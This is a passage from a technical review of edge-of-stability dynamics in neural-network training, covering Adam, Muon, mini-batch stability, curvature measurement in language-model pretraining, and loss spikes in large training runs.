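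A more demanding prediction is that the gradient should reverse at every step when W = 2. This follows because, on a quadratic without momentum, the next gradient's component along the current one is 1 − W times the current gradient, measured in the rescaled coordinates. Fong and Yang varied one setting at a time on a small network and measured the cosine between successive gradients, which is −1 for exact reversal. The median cosine was between −0.89 and −1.00 in all sixteen cases.

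Much of the motion is thus back and forth, and averaging successive iterates removes it. Late in two longer runs, the loss midway between successive iterates was, without momentum, about half the loss at the iterates and, with momentum, about two-thirds. Mini-batches weaken the whole pattern when momentum is used. With β₁ = 0.9 and batches of 1% of the training images, the median active curvature was only 0.21.

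### Rod Flow for Adam

Rod Flow replaces a fast oscillation with a slowly changing rod between consecutive iterates. At the edge of stability, Adam's gradient average flips together with the parameters, so Regis and Chewi let each end of the rod represent both. The average q needs no rod, because squaring removes the sign flips. It follows the smooth equation

dq/dt = (1 − β₂)[(g₊² + g₋²)/2 − q]

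where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at the two ends. A longer rod produces larger gradients and so a larger q, which is the second feedback path in continuous time.

Regis and Chewi tested the model on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer, each trained full-batch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It tracked the centre of Adam's oscillation several orders of magnitude more closely than a continuous-time model without oscillations, and it levelled off at the correct preconditioned sharpness. However, the three runs used β₁ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, all below the usual 0.9, and Regis and Chewi report that the model is less accurate at high momentum. They suspect this is due to four-step cycles, which a rod with two ends cannot represent. The comparison also starts only after the oscillation has settled, so it does not test whether the model can predict a run from the beginning.

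### Muon breaks the frozen-preconditioner test

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales the step for each weight matrix as a whole instead of for each parameter separately. Any momentum matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, the strengths of M along those directions. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and takes the step −ηUVᵀ. If M has singular values 10 and 0.1, the step moves equally far along both directions. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ by applying a matrix polynomial a few times.

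When M has full row rank, UVᵀ equals (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, so Muon has a preconditioner and a preconditioned sharpness, as Adam does. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) measured this sharpness for a network with five hidden layers, trained full-batch on a small part of CIFAR-10. With unnormalized momentum of 0.9, the frozen threshold is 3.8/η. Preconditioned sharpness rose above this threshold, but training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's updates align poorly with the sharpest directions, but did not test this.

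Freezing the preconditioner is also much harder to justify for Muon than for Adam. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam's q averages over roughly a thousand steps and barely changes during one oscillation, but Muon recomputes its preconditioner from the current momentum M at every step. If M doubles, the preconditioner halves and the step stays the same length, whereas the frozen model would double the step. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* that the frozen model fails similarly for RMSProp when its averaging is short.

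### Measuring steps with another norm

Islamov and colleagues avoid the preconditioner by changing how they measure the length of a step. Gradient descent chooses the step d that minimizes

gᵀd + ‖d‖²/(2η)

where ‖d‖ is ordinary length. Other norms, or definitions of length, give other optimizers. If length means the largest absolute change in any parameter, every parameter moves equally far, in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. If it means the largest singular value in any layer's update, the result is spectral descent, whose steps are those of Muon without momentum, multiplied by the size of the gradient. The matching "generalized sharpness" is the largest value of dᵀHd over steps of length 1. It equals ordinary sharpness for gradient descent and preconditioned sharpness when D is fixed.

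These optimizers were tested with full-batch training on small image networks and a Transformer trained on Shakespeare. Generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there or slightly above, while in spectral descent on CIFAR-10 the ordinary sharpness stayed far below. At several checkpoints in a spectral-descent run, training was also continued on a quadratic approximation of the loss, fixed at that checkpoint. The approximation tracked the real loss before generalized sharpness reached 2/η, but training on it quickly diverged from checkpoints after that point. This supports reading the plateau as a stability limit. Its exact position is less certain, because generalized sharpness is defined by a maximum that is computationally hard to find for most of these norms, and the approximate search can underestimate it.

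Muon omits the factor that scales the step with the gradient's size, so the threshold on generalized sharpness becomes 2N/η, where N is the sum of the gradient's singular values over all layers. N tends to zero near a minimum, so at a constant learning rate the generalized sharpness eventually exceeds the threshold, even if the loss is gently curved.

For positive-definite quadratics, Islamov and colleagues prove convergence from every starting point when generalized sharpness is below 2/η. Above that threshold, they prove divergence only from starting points on a particular line, although the experiments suggested that divergence is much more common. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) shows that this gap cannot be closed in general. One of its examples has two parameters and a norm that combines two ordinary ones. In this norm, the curvature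 is 1.5 along the direction (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1). At η = 1.6, each step multiplies the error by −1.4 along the first direction and by −0.6 along the second.

Under gradient descent, a start near (1, 1) would diverge, because any small component along the steeper direction would grow. Here the norm couples the two directions, and nearby starts are drawn towards (1, 1) and converge. At learning rates between the two thresholds, 4/3 and 2, about a third of starting directions lead to convergence. Among smooth norms, only those that come from an inner product, such as ordinary length or length rescaled by a fixed D, guarantee that almost every start diverges above 2/η on every such quadratic. The norms behind sign descent and Muon are not smooth, so the theorem does not cover them.

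With Muon, too, the loss can stall without the steps reversing. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a quadratic example in which each step subtracts η from every singular value of the gradient, and a direction flips if its value becomes negative. If the three values are all 0.8η, all three directions flip and the next step exactly undoes the last. If they are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, only the first direction flips, and the cosine between the two steps is 1/3. The first step lowers the loss by 0.9η² in both cases. In language models, they similarly find that the loss stalls from step to step while successive updates are nearly perpendicular.

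### A control-theoretic case for equal rates

None of this explains why equalizing the singular values should help. Hong, in *Spectral Equalization Minimizes Total Training Energy*, treats the optimizer as a feedback controller and adds up the squared back-propagated error over the whole run. For a stable linear loop, this "total training energy" is the squared H₂ norm, a standard measure of a system's total response to a brief disturbance.

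A simplified version shows the argument. If each step multiplies the error in one direction, or mode, by ρ, a unit error contributes

1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − ρ²)

Two modes with ρ = 0.5 and 0.9 contribute 1.33 + 5.26 = 6.59 to the energy. If both have ρ = 0.7, the average rate is the same but the total is only 3.92. Raising one rate from 0.7 to 0.9 adds more energy than lowering the other to 0.5 removes, so equal rates minimize the energy for a given average rate.

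Hong's result assumes a quadratic loss whose curvature matrix splits into two smaller factors for each layer. It compares only controllers with the same weighted average rate, and it applies to Muon only to the extent that Muon's updates align with the directions of those factors. The match is also loose because Muon's steps have a fixed length, so they reduce an error by a fixed amount rather than a fixed fraction. The theory also assumes a stable loop, since the H₂ norm is finite only for one, so it gives no new limit on the learning rate.

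The evidence comes from networks with one to three layers trained on MNIST. Muon spread the energy more evenly than SGD or AdamW in every hidden matrix that Hong monitored. It also had the lowest total energy in two of the three matrices, and its advantage was concentrated in low-curvature directions.

Another control-inspired study, *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Smoothed Matrix-Polar Spectral Gradient Flows for Muon-Type Optimization* (2026), finds a Lyapunov function for a smoothed version of Muon. In the unsmoothed flow dX/dt = −UVᵀ, where X is a weight matrix and UVᵀ now comes from its gradient, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient's singular values. Like other continuous-time models, though, this one gives no limit on the learning rate.

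Measurements on a language model with 64 million parameters suggest that Muon's equal steps do not equalize contraction rates very well. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) reports that the best step along the leading singular direction of Muon's momentum was nearly ten times smaller than along most of the others. Because Muon uses one step size for all of them, the leading direction reaches the edge of stability first and limits the step size for the rest. This fits Hong's view that equal contraction rates matter more than equal singular values.

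## Mini-batch noise and language-model pretraining

The thresholds for gradient descent, momentum and Adam all assume that every step uses the same loss. In practice each step uses a random mini-batch, and every batch has its own gradient and Hessian. When curvature varies from batch to batch, training can become unstable at a learning rate that would be stable for the average curvature.

### Mean-square stability

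Take one parameter x with its minimum at zero, and suppose that a batch has curvature 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average curvature is 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. With mini-batches, a step multiplies x either by 1 or by 1 − 4η. On average it multiplies x² by

½ + ½(1 − 4η)² = 1 − 4η + 8η²

This is below 1 only if η < 0.5. At η = 0.6, the two multipliers are 1 and −1.4, and the average of x² over many runs grows by 48% per step. The average of x still shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step, which looks like fast convergence, but the runs are moving apart in both directions and their positions cancel in the average.

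Researchers therefore judge noisy training by mean-square stability, which requires the average squared distance from the fixed point to stay bounded but not to converge to zero. Each batch usually has its minimum in a different place, so the parameters keep jittering as long as η stays constant.

For one parameter whose curvature has average λ and variance v across batches, the limit is

η < 2λ/(λ² + v)

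Averaging over b independent examples divides the variance by b. If the curvatures of single examples are 0 and 4, the limit becomes b/(b + 1), which is 0.5 for one example, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. Smaller batches lower the limit even though the average loss is the same.

Mean-square stability can be stricter than what a typical run needs to converge. If the two multipliers were 0.1 and −1.5, the average of x² would grow by 13% per step, but one step of each kind would shrink x to 15% of its size, so almost every run would converge. The average would grow because of a few runs with long streaks of the −1.5 multiplier.

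Noise also reduces the benefit of momentum. In the 0-or-4 example, unnormalized heavy-ball with β = 0.9 raises the full-batch limit on η from 1 to 1.9. The same calculation for average squares gives a mini-batch limit of 0.095, compared with 0.5 without momentum. Momentum still raises the limit on the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), but by a factor of 1.9 with mini-batches, compared with 19 with full batches.

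For a model with d parameters, the test requires a matrix with d² rows, because it tracks the average product of every pair of parameters. With 43 million parameters, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ rows, so researchers need substitutes.

### Batch sharpness

Cohen and colleagues limited their 2/η result to full-batch training and noted that small batches steer SGD towards lower sharpness. Lee and Jang, in *A new characterization of the edge of stability*, proposed measuring the curvature of the full loss along mini-batch gradients. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, went further and used each batch's own curvature as well. If batch B has gradient g and Hessian H, its batch sharpness is

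E[gᵀHg] / E[|g|²]

where E averages over batches. This is the curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own batch, with extra weight on batches that have large gradients. In the 0-or-4 example, the gradient is zero whenever the curvature is 0, so only the 4 counts. Batch sharpness is then 4, and 2/4 gives exactly the mean-square limit of 0.5.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with plain SGD. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there regardless of batch size. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and smaller batches gave lower levels.

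A run's loss can oscillate even when the run is not at this edge. For example, if every example has curvature 1 but a different minimum, SGD oscillates at any constant learning rate but diverges only above η = 2. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish oscillation caused by noise alone from oscillation at the curvature limit by changing the settings during a run. If noise alone causes the oscillation, a slightly larger η widens it and the run settles again. At the curvature limit, the same change moves the parameters to a different region and the loss spikes. In their experiments, raising η or shrinking the batch caused such spikes only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold at the time, so it would not have predicted the spikes. Lowering η restarted progressive sharpening.

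As a practical test, Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, recommends restarting from a saved checkpoint with a slightly larger learning rate or smaller batch and comparing the result with an unchanged continuation. Beneventano also averages the ratio gᵀHg/|g|² over batches instead of dividing the average of gᵀHg by the average of |g|². The two results can differ greatly. For example, if curvature is 1 or 3 with equal chance, the average ratio is 2, while the ratio of averages is 2.8.

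That example also shows a gap in the theory. Its mean-square limit is η = 0.8, but setting its batch sharpness of 2.8 equal to 2/η gives 0.71. At η = 0.75, batch sharpness is above 2/η, yet the average squared error shrinks by 19% per step. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that squared gradients grow exponentially if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η, but their proof doesn't cover smaller excesses. They treat the constant in that margin as absolute, but it has to depend on the loss. Multiplying both curvatures by 100 and dividing η by 100 leaves the run unchanged, but it makes the excess 100 times larger and, if the constant is fixed, the margin 100 times smaller. The plateau at 2/η is therefore better supported by measurement than by proof, and the measurements come only from image classification without momentum or Adam.

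### Why full-batch sharpness stops lower

Full-batch sharpness can end up below 2/η either by rising more slowly or by stopping earlier. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, study the slower rise, which they call conservative sharpening. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the earlier stop by adding noise to the self-stabilization equations for full-batch training.

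In those equations, a is the swing along the sharpest direction, y is the excess of sharpness over 2/η, α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and γ = |∇S|². Let ζ be the gradient noise along the sharpest direction and s² its variance. The swing now follows

aₖ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₖ)aₖ − ηζₖ

Sharpness stays level only if the average of a² equals δ² = 2α/γ, as before. For that average to stay level too, the first term must shrink the swings by as much as the noise enlarges them:

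δ² = (1 + ηy)²δ² + η²s²

For small y, this gives

y ≈ −ηs²/(2δ²) = −ηγs²/(4α)

Without noise, the oscillations persist only if sharpness reaches the threshold. Random gradients help sustain them, so mini-batch training can stop sharpness from rising while it is still below the threshold. The gap between sharpness and the threshold should be inversely proportional to batch size, because s² is.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the sharpness gap between SGD and full-batch training scaled as batch size to the power −1.27, against a predicted −1. The noise variance scaled as batch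 size to the power −1.21, so the gap followed the noise closely. α is hard to measure, and Liao and colleagues checked only how the gap varies with batch size, not whether the formula gives its actual size.

The formula also does not fit the earlier experiments well. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks and learning rates. When they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, sharpness still climbed to 2/η, whereas the formula predicts that any noise with enough variance along the sharpest direction should lower sharpness. Their noise was either equal in all directions or matched to SGD's one parameter at a time, so it may have had too little variance along the sharpest direction. A run with noise matched to SGD's along that direction would show whether noisy gradients are enough to lower sharpness or whether the curvature must vary as well.

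The follow-up *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) studies small-batch training with momentum. As its title indicates, momentum keeps sharpness lower in this setting, whereas in full-batch training it allows sharpness to rise higher. The 0-or-4 example shows the same reversal when η is the same with and without momentum.

### Measuring curvature with forward passes

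These measures all require multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of such products. The fast attention code used in large language models often cannot compute them. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian by using a line search. The search finds the smallest learning rate, ηc, at which a step in the optimizer's next update direction would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/ηc.

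The search starts from the previous estimate of ηc. It doubles or halves the learning rate until it has one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then halves the interval between them about four times. The search takes five or six forward passes, which only evaluate the loss.

If the loss is quadratic and the step is −ηd, critical sharpness equals dᵀHd/(dᵀg). For plain gradient descent, this is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the sharpness. In a full-batch test on CIFAR-10, it also did not reflect most of progressive sharpening. Critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then jumped to 2/η, while sharpness climbed steadily. With mini-batches, both rose gradually.

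A critical sharpness of 2/η means only that the current step leaves the loss unchanged, so agreement with the threshold is partly automatic, as it is for Lee and Lee's ratio ζ. A comparison with preconditioned sharpness is more informative, and Kalra and colleagues also measured that quantity in their smaller models.

They first worked out how weight decay affects the threshold. Weight decay of strength w shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηw per step, so on a parabola the multiplier becomes 1 − ηw − ηλ and the threshold falls to 2/η − w. For Adam with fixed divisors, it is

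(2/η − w)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At η = 0.001, w = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, weight decay lowers the threshold from 38,000 to 37,998, so its direct effect is negligible at ordinary settings. If weight decay matters for stability, it does so by changing the weights and thus the curvature.

Kalra and colleagues then trained GPT-style models with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, at three learning rates. They used AdamW, which is Adam with this kind of weight decay, and about a million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose during a short warm-up, stayed constant for most of the run, then decayed. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the predicted threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose as the learning rate decayed. So the frozen-Adam formula, which ignores batch noise, gave the right level in language-model pretraining with large batches.

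Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed below the threshold, which Kalra and colleagues attribute to its inclusion of flatter directions. Momentum can also make critical sharpness lower than preconditioned sharpness. If the gradient along the sharpest direction changes sign at every step, Adam's moving average with β₁ = 0.9 reduces it to 1/19 of its size, so critical sharpness is 2/η when preconditioned sharpness is 38/η.

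### What saved checkpoints can show

Kalra and colleagues also studied larger models, analysing checkpoints with up to 7 billion parameters from OLMo-2, an openly published family of language models. The 7B model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, then trained on 50 billion more in a stage called mid-training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training.

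This is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs in a 7B model, but it does not show that the model was at the edge of stability. OLMo-2's learning rate fell continuously after warm-up, which raised the stability threshold, so critical sharpness could have risen while staying well below that threshold.

The measurements cannot settle this because the saved checkpoints lacked the optimizer's running averages. Kalra and colleagues rebuilt them by computing gradients for 100 steps with the parameters held fixed, then averaged their results over another 100 steps. They used batches of about 65,000 tokens, roughly one-sixtieth the size of those in the original run. The trend is credible because they used the same procedure at every checkpoint, but the smaller batch size changes both the step direction and the distance to the threshold.

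Holding the parameters fixed also removes the sign flips that cancel most of the gradient along the sharpest direction in the momentum. The rebuilt momentum may therefore have too large a component in that direction and make the critical sharpness too high.

The same line search does have a practical use at this scale, which is to measure how far a fine-tuning step can go before it raises the loss on another dataset. For a mixture of mathematics and general pretraining data, Kalra and colleagues predicted that a pretraining share of about 0.7 would allow the largest learning rate without any one task limiting it. In training, a share of about 0.6 gave the best compromise between mathematical and general performance. This is a useful prediction about forgetting, but it does not test whether training diverges.

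### Simulating a run on its quadratic model

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, so they had access to the optimizer state. They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of GPT-style models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters.

At each checkpoint, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss of every batch with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's divisors, and continued training on these approximations for 25 or 50 steps. Each step used a new batch, so the simulation included noise in both gradients and curvature. They repeated the simulation with the same sequence of batches but multiplied the learning rate by different factors. The critical factor q is the smallest factor at which the parameters diverged. If q is 1.3, for example, the model becomes unstable at about 1.3 times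 the learning rate in use. They consider a checkpoint to be at the edge of stability if q is between 0.9 and 1.1.

**Negative curvature.** Without a correction, the quadratic model diverged at every learning rate, because the loss curves downwards in some directions. If the curvature along a direction is −μ, gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 + ημ at each step, which is above 1 for any positive η. Momentum does not prevent this. The smallest model had preconditioned curvature of about −400 in some directions. At −400, with η = 0.002 and β₁ = 0.9, a displacement grows by 27% per step, or more than 100,000-fold in 50 steps. Halving η only slows the growth to 17% per step.

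The real runs remained stable, presumably because curvature changes as the parameters move. Cai and colleagues call this situation the "edge of convexity", where negative curvature is present but at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. It appeared across model sizes, batch sizes and schedules, although it weakened as the learning rate decayed. A frozen quadratic model therefore cannot predict whether a language model will diverge, even at a learning rate far below the usual threshold.

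The negative curvature is difficult to measure because a single batch exaggerates it. Suppose one batch has a curvature of 1 along one direction and −1 along another, and a second batch has the reverse. Each batch has a lowest curvature of −1, but their average loss has zero curvature in both directions. Cai and colleagues average out such differences by repeatedly applying the Hessians of fresh batches to one vector. They then add just enough curvature in every direction to stop the vector from growing.

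The simulations that estimate q also include this added curvature. Where negative curvature is a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature, the correction raises the largest positive curvature by 10% and can lower the estimated critical rate by about 9%. A checkpoint counts as at the edge only if q is within 10% of 1, so the exact count of these checkpoints is less reliable than the large shifts in q.

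For the three larger models, Cai and colleagues tried eight peak learning rates, doubling from 0.0003125 to 0.04, and tested ten checkpoints from the constant phase of each run.

| Parameters | Lower peak rates | q from 0.9 to 1.2 | Higher peak rates | q below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104M | Up to 0.01 | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 0.02 and 0.04 | 19 of 20 |
| 344M | Up to 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 26 of 30 |
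| 787M | Up to 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 0.0025 to 0.04 | 44 of 50 |

In the 104M model, q stayed close to 1 over a 32-fold range of learning rates. If the curvature had stayed fixed, q would also have varied 32-fold, so the curvature must have adapted to the learning rate, as it does in small networks trained on full batches.

At higher learning rates, this adaptation failed. With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the rate in use. These runs ended with a higher loss, but the 787M model still completed training at 0.04, so a run at ten times the critical rate does not necessarily fail.

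The best learning rate can be above the critical one. For the 787M model, the best rate was 0.0025, which falls in the right-hand part of the table. Only 6 of the 50 checkpoints in that part had q of at least 0.9, so at least 4 of the 10 checkpoints at the best rate were beyond the edge of stability. An engineer who lowered the learning rate until the quadratic model was stable might well have trained a worse language model.

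**Batch size.** In the 43M model, q stayed near 1 for most of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, q was near 1 only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onwards the simulation stayed bounded at every learning rate tried.

This is the opposite of the 0-or-4 example, in which smaller batches are less stable. Cai and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the square root of batch size, which may partly explain the difference. Adam's divisors could also contribute, although the study did not test this. Where noise dominates the gradients, halving the batch makes the divisors about 1.4 times larger, while the learning rate falls by the same factor. Together, these changes would double q unless the loss became sharper.

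The batch size at which the edge appears varied between datasets. Across five datasets, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch size that keeps the final loss within 0.3% of the best. Five datasets is a small sample, and neither batch size was consistently larger than the other. But the correlation makes sense if both depend on when noise stops dominating the gradient.

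**Learning-rate decay.** Training can also leave the edge when the learning rate falls. In the 43M model with a peak rate of 0.002, an abrupt cut to 60% of the peak raised the median q to 1.3, and a cut to 45% raised it to 1.4. With unchanged curvature, q would have risen to about 1.7 and 2.2, so sharpening offset part of the increase, but no later checkpoint in either run returned to the edge. After a cut to 30%, most simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tried.

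Whether training returned to the edge also depended on the peak learning rate. After a cut to 70%, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were at the edge with a peak rate of 0.008, 7 with 0.004, and none with 0.0005.

### How far the two studies agree

Results agree most clearly for models of about 100 million parameters in the constant phase of training. Kalra and colleagues compared an eigenvalue with a formula that ignores noise, while Cai and colleagues ran a simulation that includes it. Both found that training stays close to its stability limit. Their agreement also suggests that, with batches of half a million tokens or more, differences in curvature between batches shift the limit only slightly.

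Their accounts of learning-rate decay are compatible. Kalra and colleagues report that sharpness rises as the learning rate falls, and Cai and colleagues find that it often rises more slowly than the threshold. If that also holds at 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 could have become steadily sharper while moving away from the edge. Critical sharpness measured at a small batch size cannot distinguish such a run from one that stayed at the edge throughout.

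The results for small batches are harder to reconcile with the work on SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano found batch sharpness at 2/η for every batch size, whereas Cai and colleagues found no edge below a certain size. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the optimizer. In Fong and Yang's image experiments, Adam with momentum and small batches also stayed far below its threshold. Measuring batch sharpness and q on the same run would show whether the two definitions of the edge also differ, but nobody has done this yet.

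Cai and colleagues' setup also differs from ordinary pretraining. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257, and removed text with rare tokens from the data used for measurement. Adam's divisors are tiny for the parameters of rare tokens, so these parameters can dominate the largest preconditioned eigenvalues. The models they trained also included two changes to the attention layers that stabilize training. It remains open how often a production model, with a large vocabulary and many rare tokens, would be at the edge by the same test. Finding out for a 7B model would require its optimizer state and simulations at the original batch size.

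## Loss spikes in large training runs

A run that tolerates steps near its stability limit can still have a loss spike, a sudden jump in training loss far beyond its usual fluctuations. Many spikes subside within a few steps, but sometimes the loss stays high, and engineers have to return to a checkpoint and repeat the lost training.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents loss spikes in a language model with 375 billion parameters, trained with AdamW on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its detector counts a spike when the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. It found 376 spikes, 222 of them in parts of the run that the engineers later discarded. The engineers usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. In 40 cases they went back further, and the longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

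Some spikes recurred after restarts. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The system resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again almost immediately. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but the problem recurred about a thousand steps later. The system then restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times, until rolling back slightly further ended the loop.

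*COPUS* (2026) reports that the training loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM spiked about 20 times, and that engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the offending data. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily in a 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

### Adam's correction can come too late

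When Adam crosses its frozen threshold, which is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9, its gradients grow. This normally raises q, the average of their squares, which shortens the steps. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, attribute loss spikes to a delay in this correction.

The averaging causes the delay. With β₂ = 0.999, √q can fall by at most 0.05% per step. If the gradients shrink faster than that, they become tiny compared with √q, and new gradients then contribute almost nothing to the average. The average therefore keeps falling, and the effective step η/√q keeps growing, even after the gradients have started to grow again.

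For example, on a parabola with curvature λ and without momentum, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ/√q, so the run becomes unstable when ηλ/√q exceeds 2. If β₂ = 0.99 and the gradient is only a hundredth of √q at that moment, the average q keeps falling, and the multiplier, which starts at −1, grows in size by about 1% per step. The error has grown by 3% after 3 steps and by 56% after 10. After 30 steps, the error has grown about 65-fold and the loss about 4,000-fold. The gradient exceeds √q and starts to raise it only at that point.

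A brief crossing of the threshold is harmless because the run only oscillates if q responds within a few steps. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs on a parabola, with momentum and β₂ = 0.99, the run crossed the threshold at step 782, but q kept falling until step 845, which produced a large spike. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, q kept up with the gradients and the loss only oscillated. Lowering η did not prevent the spikes, because √q fell further until η/√q reached about 38 again.

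In a network, the gradient also has to point along the unstable direction for the loss to spike. At first most of it points elsewhere, and the loss keeps falling even though the preconditioned sharpness is above the stability threshold. The unstable component grows at every step, so the gradient turns towards the sharpest direction. The loss jumps when the preconditioned curvature along the gradient exceeds the threshold. In a two-layer network, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the spike began. By step 206, q had grown enough for the loss to start falling again.

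Bai and colleagues then studied two Transformers. The first had about 10 million parameters and trained on synthetic reasoning sequences. Its loss spiked seven times, and before each spike q fell by 0.1% per step in several parameter groups, the fastest rate that β₂ = 0.999 allows. The second had 187 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They tracked the curvature through one representative spike in this run and again found it above the threshold. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer.

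To cope with batch noise, they required the curvature along the gradient to stay above the threshold for three consecutive steps. This test matched all seven spikes in the smaller Transformer. But the test at step t uses the curvature at step t + 1, so it cannot be used to make a forecast at step t. The match is also partly automatic, for the same reason as with Lee and Lee's ratio ζ.

The experiments show that a slow q can cause spikes, but not that it causes most spikes in large runs. K2-Horizon used β₂ = 0.95, well below the 0.999 in these experiments, and still spiked hundreds of times. DeepSeek-V4 trained most of its parameters with Muon, which does not use an average of squared gradients.

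### Growth when every eigenvalue shows decay

Another proposal concerns temporary growth that the eigenvalue test misses. Even with a spectral radius below 1, errors in a linear system can grow before they die out. This can happen when the update matrix is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Two long eigenvector components can almost cancel at the start, but if they then shrink or rotate differently, they no longer cancel and the total error grows.

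Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, gives an example with momentum on a parabola. The state is the parameter error x and the accumulated gradient v. With η = 0.18, β = 0.9 and curvature 5, each step multiplies the state by

[0.1, −0.162; 5, 0.9]

Both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.949, so every error eventually decays. But from (x, v) = (1, 0), the state moves to (0.1, 5), (−0.8, 5) and then (−0.89, 0.5). The length of the state vector grows from 1 to 5 in the first step.

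Much of that growth depends on the units of v. In this example x never exceeds its starting value, and the jump is all in v, a sum of gradients. If we measure v by the distance it moves the parameter, ηv, the eigenvalues stay the same but the largest possible growth in one step falls from 5.1 to 1.4. In either units, the loss still rises from 0.025 to 2.0 between the first and third steps because of the familiar overshoot of momentum.

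Ghosh proposes the condition number C of the eigenvectors as a warning signal. C equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows as they become closer to parallel. After t steps, an error is at most Cρᵗ times its original size, where ρ is the spectral radius. Once Cρᵗ falls to 1, the error can no longer exceed its original size. Ghosh treats the time at which this happens as a measure of advance warning, but it only limits when growth can occur, and a large C does not guarantee growth.

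The test used a network with 241 parameters and a learning rate 1.7 times the momentum threshold. The loss spiked nine times in the first 95 steps. C ranged from 50 to 500 then and from 10 to 30 afterwards, apart from isolated peaks. C gave no warning of the first two spikes measured and 10 to 45 steps' warning of later ones. Plain sharpness did better, crossing its threshold around step 10 and giving 23 to 85 steps' warning. With Adam, C gave no usable signal.

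Even this modest result does not test the main idea, because the spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04, so the run never entered the regime where all eigenvalues indicate decay. In five further runs with a gentler start, C stayed between about 30 and 100 without sharp spikes, so an alarm set at 50 could easily have gone off falsely.

### Causes that engineers found elsewhere

PaLM's loss spikes appear to have depended on the combination of particular batches and the state of the model. Skipping data got the run past the spikes, but they did not return when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from other checkpoints. The repeated failures in K2-Horizon also fit this explanation if the replays used the same data order, because rolling back further got the run past the same steps. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that skipping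 the triggering batches in small models only postponed the next spike.

**Attention logits.** A Transformer computes how much one token attends to another from an attention logit, the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If the logits grow very large, nearly all the attention goes to one token. Muon is prone to this, and the largest-scale evidence comes from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot (unrelated to K2-Horizon). Bai et al. (2025), in *Kimi K2*, added logit clipping to Muon and trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This single run doesn't show how many spikes would have occurred without clipping.

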